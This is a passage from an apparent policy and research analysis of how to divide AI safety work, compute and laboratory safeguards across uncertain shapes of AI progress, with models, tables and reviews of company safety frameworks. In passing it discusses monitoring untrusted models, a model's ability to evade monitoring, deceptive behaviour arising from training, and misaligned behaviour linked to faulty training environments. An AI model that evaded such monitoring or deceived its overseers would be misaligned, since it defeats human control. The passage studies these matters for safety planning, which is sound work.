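|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 1 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| 1, 1 and 2 | 23% | 31% | 46% |

If levelling growth has double the leverage instead of superexponential growth, the ratio of superexponential growth's share to levelling growth's share changes from 2:1 to 1:2. With equal leverage, the same change would require the odds to move from 40:20 to 20:40. The dispute over leverage therefore matters as much as the dispute over dates, although Delaney's *What timelines to act on* points out that dates have received far more attention.

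The logarithm is a convenient assumption, not a measured relationship. If the benefit grew with the square root of effort, returns would diminish more slowly and the shares would be proportional to (pL)². Leverage of 2, 1 and 1 would then give shares of 59%, 26% and 15%. If returns did not diminish at all, all the effort should go to the scenario with the highest pL.

The rule applies to the whole field, not to each funder separately. Suppose 100 researchers already work on the problem, with 20 on superexponential growth, 50 on exponential growth and 30 on levelling growth. A new funder can pay for 20 more. With leverage of 2, 1 and 1, a field of 120 should be split 55, 37 and 28, so all 20 new researchers should work on superexponential growth. A real funder would have to guess the existing split, which Delaney suggests someone analyse.

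### Which scenario offers the most leverage?

Most of the debate about leverage is about when advanced AI will arrive, which is only partly related to the shape of progress. The longest reported time horizon is about 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace it reaches a working year (2,000 hours) in about 20 months, or in about 14 if each doubling takes 15% less time than the last. Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth therefore both count as short timelines in this debate. Medium and long timelines mostly require growth to slow, or a large gap between benchmark tasks and real research.

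In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave an early argument for working on risks that might come soon. Extra work has diminishing returns, nobody knows when each risk will arrive, and more people will probably join the field later. Cotton-Barratt concludes that the field may be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon, even if they are relatively unlikely, because there will be no time to address them later.

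Expected newcomers can greatly change how today's researchers should be divided. Suppose there are 100 researchers now, with equal leverage and the same 30:40:30 odds. Nobody else would join in time under superexponential growth, but 50 people would under exponential growth and 200 would if growth levels off. The best division is then 64 researchers for superexponential growth, 36 for exponential growth and none for growth that levels off. This assumes that newcomers can do the same work later, which is false for work that must be done in sequence over many years, including training the newcomers.

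In reply to Ord's case for broad timelines, Ryan Greenblatt argued that most people should still focus on short ones. He thinks short timelines are riskier, researchers can target them better because less will have changed by then, and work aimed at them will transfer well if progress is slower. *Timelines to what* quantifies Greenblatt's views. It weights each period by the importance of the decisions about AI that people will make in it, then by leverage.

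| Period | Importance of decisions | Leverage | Resulting weight | Weight if leverage is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 3% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 15% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 12% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 71% |

The post applies these weights to a person considering a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028. The degree would make later work 40% more effective through 2036. By importance alone, the degree scores slightly higher than starting work at once, 63 points to 60. With leverage included, it scores lower, 61 to 87, because the student misses the period that counts most.

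The leverage figures determine this result, and they are weak. They come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and according to the post they may be totally wrong. The last column of the table shows how much the result changes when they are reversed.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, also considers how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover by AI, which these arguments leave out. Preventing a takeover is worth more if what follows is better. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of a near-best future, given no takeover, if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They did this by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, empowering people with good enough values, and then avoiding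 serious failures in how people reflect on and reconcile their values.

| Estimate by | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which still leaves 2035 well ahead. In both sets of estimates, concentration of power lowers the figure for 2027, and the growing influence of authoritarian governments, mainly China's, lowers it for 2045. By these estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

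MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start today meet that threshold and should focus on short timelines. Funders probably do not, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two and they gain more from waiting. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. For work that would improve the future if takeover is avoided, such as preventing coups, they tentatively favour 2045, when they think humanity is more likely to have avoided takeover.

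They do not put much weight on their numbers, and say they could have put 2027 ahead if they had made the estimates on a different day. Even if the numbers are right, a difference of 30% to 50% is small compared with the ninefold range of leverage in *Timelines to what*. The dispute therefore depends mainly on how much risk people could remove on each timeline, which Forethought does not estimate.

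#### Why optimists and pessimists disagree about leverage

Delaney lists four reasons to act on short timelines and five to act on long ones. Two of these reasons explain how people who agree about when advanced AI will arrive can disagree about where safety work would help most. Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out well may expect most of the danger to lie in unusually fast scenarios and so work on those, while someone who thinks disaster is very likely may see the best chance of success in slow scenarios.

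A simple model gives both conclusions. Let q be the chance of a good outcome, and suppose that each doubling of effort adds a small fixed amount to its log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). The gain in q is then proportional to q(1 − q), which is greatest at 50% and small near 0% and 100%. If we use q(1 − q) as the leverage, a hypothetical optimist and pessimist who assign the same odds to the three shapes reach opposite plans.

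| | Superexponential | Exponential | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist's chance of a good outcome | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Optimist's best division of effort | 58% | 33% | 8% |
| Pessimist's chance of a good outcome | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Pessimist's best division of effort | 5% | 32% | 63% |

A riskier scenario offers more leverage only while its outcome is still reasonably open, and experts disagree widely about how open it is.

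Delaney also gives practical reasons to plan for short timelines. Switching from short-term to long-term work when progress disappoints is easier than the reverse, and forecasters have a better idea of which companies and methods will matter soon. Some reasons favour longer timelines. Many people in the field are junior and will have more influence later, and some projects, such as certain international agreements, need many steps in sequence. Delaney leans slightly towards short timelines and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks advanced AI has a 30% chance of arriving. Delaney also thinks people should specialise, with staff at AI developers and in key government posts planning for very short timelines and secondary school students for longer ones, even if they all make the same forecast.

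### Plans that are ready at any time

A planner can avoid part of the dispute by choosing work that is useful early and improves with time. In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out such a plan for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They were highly uncertain about dates but found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they wanted an "anytime" approach, consisting of safeguards that the company could put in place quickly if it had to.

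Because of this requirement, Shah and colleagues concentrated on methods that fit into the way companies already train and run AI systems. One group of these methods is meant to produce a well-behaved model, for example by having AI systems help people judge another system's work. The other limits the harm if that fails, by monitoring the model and restricting what it can access, as a company might do with an employee it doesn't trust. They left slower foundational research out of scope, although they grant that it could bring greater safety benefits.

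The plan can cope with some superexponential growth. It relies on capabilities not jumping far ahead of gradual increases in computing power and research effort, but it doesn't limit how fast those inputs grow in calendar time. If AI systems speed up research, developers would still pass through intermediate levels of capability and could test their safeguards at each one, but they would have less time to do so. Shah and colleagues therefore expect AI systems eventually to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on safety.

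If progress levelled off, the safeguards would still work on existing systems, but the extra years would bring less benefit unless foundational research had already begun. If progress later resumed with a very different kind of AI, safeguards designed for today's training methods might not work on it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors aim for "anytime preparedness" by running a short and a long track at once. The short track fine-tunes an existing model into a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm if an AI system carried out a request. If that probability is above a set threshold, the system does not answer.

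The long track would train a "Scientist AI" from scratch. One part would generate theories that explain observations, and another would use those theories to calculate the probability of an answer to a question. The system would have no lasting goals of its own. Bengio and co-authors expect much stronger safety guarantees from this design because it avoids reinforcement learning and imitation of people, which they consider sources of deceptive behaviour.

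The proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. Under superexponential growth, a guardrail built from last year's model would soon fall short, so the team would have to rebuild it at ever shorter intervals. Under slower growth, each version would last longer and leave more staff for the long track.

### Sorting research by lead time

If a project has to be ready when AI can do year-long tasks, its deadline is about 14 months away on the superexponential curve described above and about 20 on the exponential one. The table sorts several kinds of research against those deadlines. The lead times are rough judgements, and a team that has already started needs less time.

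| Work | Lead time | Shapes under which it is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed plans for using existing techniques | Weeks to months | All three |
| Monitoring and access controls for current systems | Months to a year | All three |
| Guardrail fine-tuned from an existing model | About a year | All three, with little to spare under superexponential growth |
| Oversight methods that still need basic experiments | One and a half years | Exponential and levelling |
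| Scientist AI trained from scratch | Several years | Levelling |
| Recruiting students, or building a safety field in another country | Five years or more | Levelling |
| Mathematical theory of agents and their decisions | Ten years or more | Levelling |

Most of the work that only a levelling curve leaves time for takes several years. Small differences between exponential and superexponential growth affect only projects that take 14 to 20 months. A planner choosing between one-year and ten-year projects therefore needs to know whether growth will slow substantially, and gains little from knowing which of the two growth curves is correct.

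The deadlines could also be too early. They are based on tasks that a computer can check, and OpenAI and Google reported far shorter horizons for their in-house work. If horizons must double four more times before AI systems do real research as well as they do benchmark tasks, that would take another 14 months under exponential growth. Two-year and perhaps three-year projects would then have time to finish, but ten-year ones still would not.

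### Could AI systems finish the long projects?

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post from April 2025, argues that slow research can be worthwhile even if people will never have time to finish it. Future AI systems could continue the work, and would do it better if people had already stated the problems clearly. Without that earlier work, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The argument mainly concerns agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they make decisions, because work on monitoring or understanding current models may be useful soon anyway.

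How much this helps depends on how much of the work's value survives the handover. Suppose a short project is worth 1 under every shape. A long project is worth v if growth levels off and people can finish it, and a fraction s of that if AI systems have to continue it under either growing curve. With equal leverage and a 30% chance of levelling off, the long project is the better choice if

v × (0.3 + 0.7s) > 1.

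| Fraction of value that survives, s | Value the long project needs, v |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 |

One commenter guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful, which corresponds to an s of 0.1. At that value, the chance of a handover lowers the bar for long projects by about a fifth. It would greatly strengthen the case for them only if about half their value survived.

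There are reasons to expect less than that. Somebody has to decide to spend computing power on the agenda, and a commenter argued that AI companies won't spend it unless their leaders already respect the agenda. Another replied that researchers outside the companies could use publicly available models. That is possible today, but companies might keep their best models to themselves, and under superexponential growth, public models that lag by 90 days could be much less capable.

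Trust is a harder problem, because people cannot safely rely on an AI system's solution to a problem in agent foundations if they cannot tell whether it is correct. In METR's November tests, AI systems were weakest on work that is hard to check, though they were improving, and the theory of agents is hard to check. Shah and colleagues likewise say that handing over safety research makes it more important for people to verify the results efficiently. An unfinished agenda could also mislead AI systems if its central ideas are wrong.

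The argument therefore supports some kinds of unfinished work much better than others. Precise problem statements, records of failed approaches and ways of checking a solution will probably keep much of their value after a handover. Large programming projects probably won't, because AI systems will soon do the programming cheaply. One commenter recommended postponing them for this reason.

### Expected value or the smallest worst regret?

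The allocation rule requires odds on the shape of AI progress, but planners may not trust any such odds. They can instead use minimax regret, which doesn't require them. A plan's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best plan for that scenario. The planner chooses the plan whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

In the example, someone who knew the true scenario would put all effort into it. A plan that gives it the share x has a regret of

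L × log(1/x).

The largest of the three regrets is smallest when all three are equal. With leverage of 2, 1 and 1, the second and third shares must each equal the square of the first, so the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. Maximising expected value gave 46%, 31% and 23%.

The plans are so similar that it hardly matters which method the planner uses. If the 30:40:30 odds are right, choosing the minimax plan is equivalent to losing just under 1% of the total budget. The loss is this small partly by luck. If the probabilities were 5% for superexponential growth, 65% for exponential growth and 30% for levelling growth, the expected-value plan would give superexponential growth about 10% of the effort. The minimax plan would still give it 50%, which would be equivalent to losing 36% of the budget.

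Minimax regret also depends on how the planner lists the scenarios. If leverage is equal across scenarios, the rule gives each an equal share of the research, so splitting "levelling off" into a low and a high ceiling would raise that scenario's total share from a third to a half without any new evidence. The rule suits a planner who has a short list of serious possibilities and no basis for ranking them. The evidence on the shape of AI progress is poor, but it is good enough to distinguish a 5% possibility from a 30% one, so planners have some basis for ranking the scenarios.

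Minimax regret still requires leverage estimates, which are the more disputed input. Suppose the true leverage is 2, 1 and 1 but the planner believes it is 1, 1 and 2. The resulting plan is as bad as losing 15% of the budget. A planner who gives both views equal weight would use the averages, 1.5, 1 and 1.5, and divide effort 35%, 31% and 35%. That plan is only as bad as losing 4% of the budget, whichever view is right. Since neither side of the leverage dispute has measurements, a funder has good reason to start near this compromise. An individual cannot split a career in the same way, so personal skills are a better guide to that choice.

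### How much computing power should go to safety?

Inside a company, researchers compete for computing power as well as for staff. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Capability, F, starts at 0 with an AI that can automate coding and ends at 1 with an AI that outperforms top experts. It grows according to

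dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK),

where K is total computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share for capability research. φ rises tenfold along the way because better AI speeds up research. Because of the square root, halving x from the usual 50% delays the end of the period by only about four months, from month 18 to month 22.

Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × (1/2 + 1/2 × √(s/5%)),

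where s is the share for safety research and σ is its productivity. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power. The monthly risk of losing control of AI rises with capability, and safety knowledge multiplies it by e^(−S).

Gan takes the main risk estimates from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If 5% of computing power goes to safety throughout, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan then asks how far that chance could fall if customers gave up about two months' worth of services over the 18-month period.

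| Division of computing power | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% for safety throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% for safety throughout, the extra taken from customers | 58% |
| More than a third for safety at first, falling to 5% halfway, the extra taken from customers | 51% |

If the starting risk is 25% instead, the last plan lowers it to 14%. Spending early works better because the knowledge gained protects against all later risk. Customers also lose less, since the models are still weaker and total computing power is smaller.

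Whether customers or capability research should give up the extra computing power depends on how much customers could use when the period ends. If they could then use more than 63.5% of the total, they would lose a lot from a slowdown, so they should give up computing power at the start. Otherwise capability research should give some up too. This threshold hardly changes if the period lasts 9 or 36 months instead of 18, so the answer doesn't depend on an accurate forecast of the pace. It depends more on how a company uses its computing power now. When capability research uses more than 64% of the total, taking computing power from it does less harm, whatever customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that figure includes free users and some safety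 work.

The model does not cover every shape, because it assumes that capability always reaches the end point and that AI speeds up the research. A laboratory whose progress levelled off would face a different problem. The advice to spend early also depends on the assumption that better AI makes capability research ten times as productive but safety research no more productive. Spending later could become better only if AI also made safety research more than about 3.2 times as productive over the period. Anyone who expects AI systems to finish today's long projects may be assuming an increase that large.

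Gan also used minimax regret to choose fixed divisions of computing power across 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where safety research did not also advance capability, the chosen division kept the chance of catastrophe within 0.3 percentage points of the chance under the best fixed division on the same grid. But if danger continued after the period ended, catastrophe was still 99% likely with the main budget, and no fixed division of that budget would have lowered that risk much.

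For all these results, Gan assumes that safety research works fairly well, setting σ so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan (2026) says in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that nobody knows how productive safety research is. In that paper's main scenario, safety knowledge has to halve the danger from the final model almost six times to bring it under a fixed ceiling. If safety research were much less productive than Gan assumes, more computing power would add little protection, and it might be better to find out which safety research works.

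### Investments that help under every shape

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published in April 2026 by the research organisation RAND, separates policies that help whenever powerful AI arrives from those that make sense only on a particular timeline. It recommends giving priority to the first group. For AI companies, that group includes safety research and the ability to evaluate new systems. For research funders, it includes better forecasting and better measurement of capabilities.

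They prefer investments that perform reasonably well in several futures, and want planners to state which of their other policies depend on a particular date for AI's arrival. They reject the simple argument that planners should prepare for early AI because being unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. That argument can justify almost any precaution, and the resulting losses, such as research that never happens, are easy to overlook.

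The allocation rule shows how much effectiveness a planner should be willing to give up for work that is useful in every scenario. Specialised work is wasted if its scenario doesn't occur. With leverage of 2, 1 and 1 in the three scenarios, spending the whole budget on general-purpose work beats the best split among specialised work if the general work is at least 35% as effective in each scenario as work designed for that scenario. Monitoring tools and evaluations can plausibly meet that standard, because companies need them at every level of capability.

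General-purpose work also has to be ready in time. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their preparations may not be if AI reaches human level by 2029, so they recommend starting immediately and favouring quick actions. A team of evaluators that takes three years to build, for example, helps only if growth slows. For a funder who begins in December 2026, this means spending first on evaluations and safeguards that can be working within about a year, and keeping a smaller share for projects that can be finished in time only if growth slows.

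## How should laboratory safety policies work when the shape is unknown?

A laboratory can avoid forecasting dates by tying its safeguards to measured capability. For example, it can promise to protect a model against theft once the model passes a certain test, whether that happens in 2027 or 2035. But the laboratory won't know that a model can pass until it next runs the test, and it may then need months to build the safeguard. Capability keeps growing during that time, so the laboratory still has to forecast growth over the next year or so.

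### How far below the danger level should a trigger be?

Suppose a laboratory tests its best system every T months, a safeguard takes S months to build, and capability doubles every d months. In the worst case, the system passes the trigger just after a test. The laboratory finds out T months later and has the safeguard S months after that. By then, capability has grown by a factor of

2^((T+S)/d),

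so the trigger has to be at least this factor below the level at which the system becomes dangerous.

If the safeguard already exists and tests are six months apart, the factor is 1.8 for a doubling time of seven months, 2.8 for four months and 8 for two months. The factor rises steeply with the time needed to build the safeguard.

| Doubling time | S = 0 | S = 3 months | S = 7.5 months | S = 12 months |
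|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 4.8 | 10 | 23 |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 | 5.7 | 13 | 32 |
| 2 months | 8 | 23 | 108 | 512 |

The figure of 7.5 months is how long one Anthropic project took. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 19 February 2026 the company set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic rewards for finding them. The company reached the goal on 6 October, ahead of its target date of 1 January 2027, though it had had only moderate confidence of success. If the work had taken until the target date, the margin at a doubling time of 3.6 months would have been 24 instead of 13.

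Suppose the danger level is a time horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year. If horizons double every 3.6 months, tests run every six months and safeguards take 7.5 months to build, the trigger should be set at about 149 hours. If horizons doubled every two months, the trigger would need to be 19 hours, which the best systems have already passed.

A laboratory that assumed the old doubling time of seven months would set the trigger at 525 hours. If the true doubling time were 3.6 months, the system could reach the danger level 6.6 months before the safeguard was ready.

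The trigger also needs a margin for measurement error. The upper end of METR's revised interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate, and allowing for an error of that size would lower the trigger from 149 hours to 65. More frequent tests would allow a higher trigger, which could be 389 hours with monthly tests and no allowance for error.

### A fixed test interval on an accelerating curve

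The formula assumes a constant doubling time. On the superexponential curve from the first section, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before. Capability on that curve grows by a factor of 3.0 in the first six months, then by factors of 4.3, 9.4 and 152 in the next three six-month periods. A margin that was ample at one test could therefore be far too small at the next.

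To keep growth between tests at a factor of 2.8, the laboratory would have to test after 5.8 months, then after another 4.5, 3.5 and 2.8 months. It could probably do this because it can automate many tests. Shortening the building time at the same rate would be harder.

If the next doubling takes d months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, all future doublings together take d/0.15 months. That is 24 months if d is 3.6, but only 13.3 months if d is 2. A laboratory with six months between tests and 7.5 months of building needs 13.5 months. On a literal reading of the curve, no margin is large enough when d is 2, so the laboratory must either start building before the trigger or slow development down.

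Under logistic growth, a margin based on the current doubling time is always large enough, because growth can only slow. The laboratory may build safeguards earlier than necessary, or build some it never needs.

A safety policy can partly adapt to the shape of AI progress by scheduling tests according to growth in computing power. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It also included a sixfold safety buffer. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for tests after every increase of more than twofold, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute grows elevenfold a year, twofold growth takes 3.5 months, fourfold growth 6.9 months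 and sixfold growth 9.0 months. If growth speeds up, these intervals shorten automatically.

The weakness of "effective" compute as a measure is that it includes better algorithms, whose contribution developers have to estimate. Raw computing power is easier to count but less informative. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including models that advanced the frontier. A trigger at 10^26 operations per training run would have missed those models.

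### What the companies' triggers look like

A safety framework of this kind names dangerous capabilities in advance and describes what the company will do if a model has them. Testing for these capabilities can be elaborate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one method in which novices attempt a simulation of the central steps of a biological attack, with and without an AI model, and testers measure how much the model helps.

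OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. For self-improvement, a model is at the High level if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is at the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This sign would appear late, because four months at that speed would bring as much progress as 20 months at the 2024 pace.

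The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety policy comes closest to the formula above. Its alert thresholds are meant to warn the company if a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If faster progress makes the buffer too small, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. This is a sensible response to superexponential growth, but it works only if someone notices the acceleration in time. The September 2025 version added a critical level for harmful manipulation.

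Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The 2023 version committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, of which Anthropic writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic (2026) lists three versions that took effect within ten weeks, on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the year's changes. Frequent revision lets a company correct a badly chosen trigger, but also move one that its models are about to reach.

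### A trigger that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how a trigger can go wrong when progress is accelerating. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would ordinarily take two. For the second, it must be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration, which is already a judgement about the shape of the curve.

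A trigger based on the pace of progress takes longer to detect than one based on the level of capability. By METR's figures, Anthropic's capability scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. Six months after a change of that size, a new model scores only about 7 points above the old trend. The error on a single score is several points, so an analyst might need about that long to be confident that the pace had changed. Over those six months, time horizons that double every 3.6 months would more than triple.

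In its stock-market prospectus of 26 October 2026, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that such a delay had already happened.

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's uncertainty range, 1.5 to 2.8 for the recent trend, is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

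On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. Acting on expectations removes some of the delay, but it requires a forecast, which triggers were supposed to make unnecessary. Outsiders cannot check this forecast because Anthropic's predictions for future models are redacted.

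The consequences so far are modest. Zinner describes plans to record critical development activity, carry out security research, systematically assess models' alignment, and use AI to look for threats from both staff and AI systems. None of these requires Anthropic to stop or slow development.

Triggers also weaken when tests become too easy. Companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its capabilities, and so its risks, are below some upper bound. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that tests that can set such a bound are disappearing, and suggests using problems nobody has solved yet. When a model passes an easy test, the laboratory can't tell from the result how far the model is past the trigger. Kinniment and colleagues likewise concluded in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

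### Limits based on pretraining loss

Under Pachocki's common limits, based partly on loss, developers would stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. The building time S then drops out of the margin formula, because capability doesn't grow while they build the safeguards. The test interval T nearly drops out as well, since developers can measure loss throughout a training run. But development may have to wait for as long as the safeguards take to build.

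In Mowshowitz's collection of reactions, a METR employee doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but considers it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

- **Loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
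- **Developers could get round the limit.** By changing how they train, they could make the measured loss worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost.
- **A limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning,** which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

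If a point on Anthropic's scale is worth about as much as one on Epoch AI's, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 corresponds to three doublings of the time horizon. A limit on loss would not have registered any of them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raised a similar objection to laws that assume larger pretraining runs are the route to more capable AI.

Common limits would also require a common measurement, since only the shapes of different companies' loss curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Developers would need a shared set of test data and would have to keep it out of everyone's training.

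Kaplan suggests tracking three things alongside loss: the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together these would cover the gains from reinforcement learning and make it harder to cheat. But measuring overall capability depends on tests that are becoming too easy, and METR took months to estimate the research speedup at a single company.

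According to Lorica's summary, Kaplan also warns that companies could find better ways to train models while a limit is in force, then apply them all at once when it is lifted. OpenAI may have released a backlog of this kind by accident in early 2026, if gw's explanation of its loss curve is right. Regulators could reduce the resulting jump by raising the limit in small steps and requiring new tests at each step.

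### Speed limits and the call for a pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people), and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. They could help particularly with the timing problem, because people with an employee's access can notice an acceleration before the next formal report.

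A law could also limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define what would count in a way that experts can apply consistently and that still slows progress if companies relabel their work. Their definition leaves room for safety research and customer access but deliberately errs towards counting too much. Such a limit doesn't require anyone to measure capability. But if algorithms keep improving, progress can continue or even accelerate under a fixed compute budget.

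The AI Futures Project wants to go further. In their 10 November update, Lifland and colleagues write that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development. Ideally, they write, the whole industry would pause and an international agreement would follow. They argue that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They add that China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

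Unlike a trigger, their call depends on a forecast. The forecast rests mostly on evidence from one company and could easily be wrong by a year or more. But a superhuman researcher arriving in mid-2027 would leave about seven months, less than the 7.5 months Anthropic needed for one safeguard. If that possibility is serious, waiting for a trigger could leave no time to act.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. But he accepts that they need to slow down. He and supporters of a pause therefore disagree about how much to slow down, how likely safety research is to succeed, and whether rivals would use the delay to overtake.

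### Can a regulator cap both risk and delay?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines a regulator who makes two promises. The first caps the chance of catastrophe in any month at close to 1%. The second sets a deadline for each level of capability, which may arrive no more than 12 months later than it would if development ran at full speed. The deadline comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country halted.

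Whether a laboratory can keep both promises depends on how much safety research reduces the danger. As in Gan's model of compute allocation, full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. To keep the final model under the ceiling, research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to safety, so the research takes 17.2 months in total. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. The laboratory can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as Gan assumes.

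The shape of progress affects this result by changing how long full-speed development takes. If it took nine months instead of 18 and everything else stayed the same, the regulator would have only 21 months, and the minimum would rise to 82%. If it took 36 months, the minimum would fall to 36%. Faster growth makes it harder to keep both promises, even though neither includes a growth rate.

Gan proposes that a laboratory learn first, by putting all its computing power into safety research, and then replay its original development path. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a laboratory that starts development a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use much of the rest for safety.

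This policy requires safety research to be more productive than the theoretical minimum, but by no more than 21%. At that productivity, the policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version that loses customers the least value requires only 7.5 months of learning, and they lose 4.1%.

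A pause in training reduces total risk only if safety research advances enough in the meantime. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model, which depends on how far capability advances, from the danger of operating an existing one, which builds up every month. A pause stops the first danger, but the second continues while existing models stay in use.

The AI Futures Project also suggests rules that don't require anyone to measure risk. One would reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. Another would make companies use nine-month-old models for their own AI research. These rules fix the development dates but leave the risk uncertain. A ceiling on risk would in principle work better when the shape of progress is unknown, because it would slow development sooner if danger grew faster. But outside assessors would have to estimate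 the monthly chance of losing control of AI, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. Regulators could check shares of computing power much more easily.

### How compute growth erodes agreements

A pause that covers only one country gives its rivals time to catch up, and one that covers several can become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It gains less from these ideas as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

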